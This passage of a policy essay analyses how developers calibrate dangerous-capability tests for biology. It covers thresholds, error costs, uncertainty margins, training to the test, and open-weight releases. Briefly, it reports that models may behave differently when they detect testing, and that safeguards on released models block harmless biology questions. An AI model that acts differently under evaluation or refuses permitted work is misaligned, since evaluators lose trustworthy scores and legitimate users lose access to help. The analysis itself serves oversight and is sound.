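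The number of flags can mean very little until someone has calibrated each test. Suppose a model has three flags and one pass, as Astra did, on four independent tests that are each as good as the invented one. The odds become 1/9 × 1.8³ × 0.2, or 0.13, which is a probability of about 11%. If two of the flags came from saturated tests, they would carry no information and the probability would be about 4%. These figures aren't estimates for Astra, because nobody knows the real rates and real tests overlap heavily.

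When every model exceeds the threshold but their scores differ, evaluators can use the score itself. Suppose that 60% of dangerous models and 10% of the others score above 60% on the first test. A model that scores above 60% then has a 40% chance of being dangerous, while one that the test flagged with a lower score has a chance of about 8%. Astra's 55.8% on the virology questions is far above the 31% threshold but also far from full marks, so the virology test might still separate models at a higher threshold. To set that threshold, researchers would need trials of models that score in that range.

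### How the costs of errors move the threshold

A developer can make two mistakes: releasing a dangerous model without strict safeguards, or imposing them on a model that didn't need them. Write k for the number of needless restrictions that would be as bad as one missed dangerous model, and p for the probability that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards work, restricting the model is better when

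p × k > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + k).

In the first example, the ratio of harmless to dangerous models is 5 to 1 among those flagged and 45 to 1 among those that pass. The developer should restrict nothing if k is below 5 and everything if k is above 45, so the test affects the decision only when k is between those values. Once the test is saturated, the ratio is 9 to 1 across all models, and the developer has to treat them all the same.

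Saturation makes decisions worse even for a developer who responds to it cautiously. With k at 20, the working test leads to 450 needless restrictions and 10 misses per 1,000 models, for a total loss of 450 + 20 × 10 = 650. After the test saturates, the developer restricts all 1,000 models. No dangerous model gets through, but 900 harmless ones are restricted, so the loss rises to 900.

The same costs determine where to put the threshold. This table compares three thresholds using invented error rates, again for 1,000 models of which 100 are dangerous.

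| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Cost if k = 10 | Cost if k = 20 | Cost if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 180 | 480 | 780 | 1,680 |
| 40% | 10 | 450 | 550 | 650 | 950 |
| 30% | 2 | 630 | 650 | 670 | 730 |

The best threshold falls from 50% to 40% and then 30% as the harm from missing a dangerous model increases. The calculation doesn't use experts' average score, so a threshold at the 80th percentile of experts would be right only by coincidence.

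SecureBio's view that a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm implies a very high k. With k at 1,000, a pass in the first example would justify an unrestricted release only if the test caught at least 99.55% of dangerous models. No biology test has nearly enough evidence to support that figure. But k should be lower if the safeguards work poorly. If they prevent only half of the harm, restricting a model achieves half as much, so k should be halved.

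### Margins for an uncertain calibration

Suppose the 90% detection rate is based on the test catching nine of ten dangerous models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If the true rate is 55%, a model that passes still has a 9% chance of being dangerous, barely less than before the test.

The developer should average over the possible detection rates and doesn't have to assume the worst. If every rate was equally plausible before the ten results, the average afterwards is 10/12, or 83%. The probability after a pass is then 3.6% instead of 2.2%, and restricting models that pass becomes worthwhile once k exceeds 27 instead of 45. A developer with k at 30 would therefore restrict a passing model that it would have released using the best estimate alone.

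Evaluators can also express a margin in points on the test. In the earlier illustration of a surrogate threshold, the fitted line reached the dangerous level at a score of 50%, but because of the band around it, evaluators could rule out danger only below 30%, a margin of 20 points. If more trials halved the width of the band, the limit would rise to 40%. Models scoring between 30% and 40% could then avoid restrictions, which gives developers a commercial reason to pay for trials.

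The score limit should include a separate margin for elicitation, because users will find better prompts and tools after release. Under OpenAI's framework, the result of any single round of testing is a lower bound on what a model can do. If later tools could add five percentage points to the score, the limit in this example should fall from 30% to 25%.

In a test of Mythos 5.1 on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave the model a million tokens, worth about $50, and told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. Reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to allow more computation or show how the score changes with it. If the score was still rising at the token limit, the release decision would need a larger margin.

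### Training to the test

If a model's release depends on its test score, developers have a reason to keep the score low, and the simplest way to do that is to train the model to refuse.

Astra's results on the tacit knowledge test show how much the scoring rule matters. Its 63.3% corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60, and the adjusted 90% to 54, so on 16 questions it refused or gave only a safe partial answer. If refusals had counted as failures, Astra would have stayed below the 80% threshold and passed. OpenAI counts them as successes, which removes the advantage of refusing. This may overstate the model's ability, but Astra would still have scored 86%, above the threshold, if it had answered the 16 questions as accurately as the other 44.

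Other ways of lowering a score, such as filtering only the tested material out of the training data, are harder to detect. Evaluators can look for scores that are out of line with the model's other results. BenchPress's predictions were typically off by about five points, so a virology score 20 points below its prediction would need an explanation. There might be a legitimate one, such as data filtering that also reduces uplift, which a small trial could test. Outside testers can also keep the questions used for the decision private and replace them regularly, though each new set needs its own calibration.

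Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, which makes low scores in particular less trustworthy.

### Restricting useful models before a trial reports

Acting on test scores can burden users to guard against a danger that a trial might not confirm. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that the safeguards sent users to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. Biologists who work on vaccines or diagnostics are among the people most likely to ask such questions.

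OpenAI's use of its High level partly supports this objection. In 2025 OpenAI applied the level to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The 2025 laboratory trial then found no clear benefit from models of that period on its main measure. More than a year after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI still described the High level for Astra as precautionary.

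But the trial couldn't exclude a doubling of the success rate, and its results no longer apply to current models. Waiting would also have left developers unprepared. In his essay for METR, Righetti points out that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because using them early lets developers reduce the number of harmless requests the safeguards block.

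Restrictions can also be partial. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly despite the risk of misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Narrower filters and special access for verified researchers would reduce the harm from a false alarm, making precaution easier to justify.

Developers who adopt safeguards as a precaution should state before a trial which result would lead them to relax those safeguards, and in which units. The result of the 2025 trial would have met a condition of "less than 10 points" but not one of "less than double". A developer who chose between these conditions after seeing the results could use the trial to justify either keeping or relaxing the safeguards.

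### Open weights and releases that can't be reversed

Righetti's proposal to release models based on test scores and run trials later suits only releases that a developer can reverse. This excludes open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. Even withdrawing a hosted model is only a partial reversal, because people keep the advice they have already received.

k depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Suppose a trial will report in six months. For a hosted model, either mistake would last about six months. Strict filters would deny legitimate users full access for that time, and releasing without them would expose the public to risk. For an open-weight model, waiting would also deny users access for six months, but a dangerous release might remain useful to attackers for three years. If the monthly harms and benefits are the same for both models, k is six times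 as high for the open-weight one.

The hosted model has a k of 4, which is below 5, so the developer could release it without strict filters even after a flag. With open weights, the same model would have a k of 24. The developer should then withhold the weights after a flag or when the test is saturated, because 24 is above both 5 and 9. Only a pass on a test that still separates models would justify releasing the weights immediately. If all new models exceed the threshold, none can pass, and a developer of open weights needs a trial or a better test before release.

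One compromise is to host the model while the trial runs and publish the weights afterwards. The trial would have to use a version without refusals, because users can remove them once the weights are public. OpenAI's framework likewise suggests additional training during the tests if the company plans to release the weights, since an attacker could do the same. But if a trial took as long to report as the 2025 trial, an open model could lose most of its commercial value to newer models in the meantime. Faster reporting would therefore help developers of open models more than anyone else.

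Those developers can reply that withholding one model achieves little when similar ones, such as Kimi K3, are already available. If existing open models give novices 15 points of uplift and a new one would give 17, withholding it prevents only two points of uplift.

OpenAI accepts a limited version of this argument in its framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Without conditions like these, each company could cite the previous release to justify releasing a model with a little more uplift.
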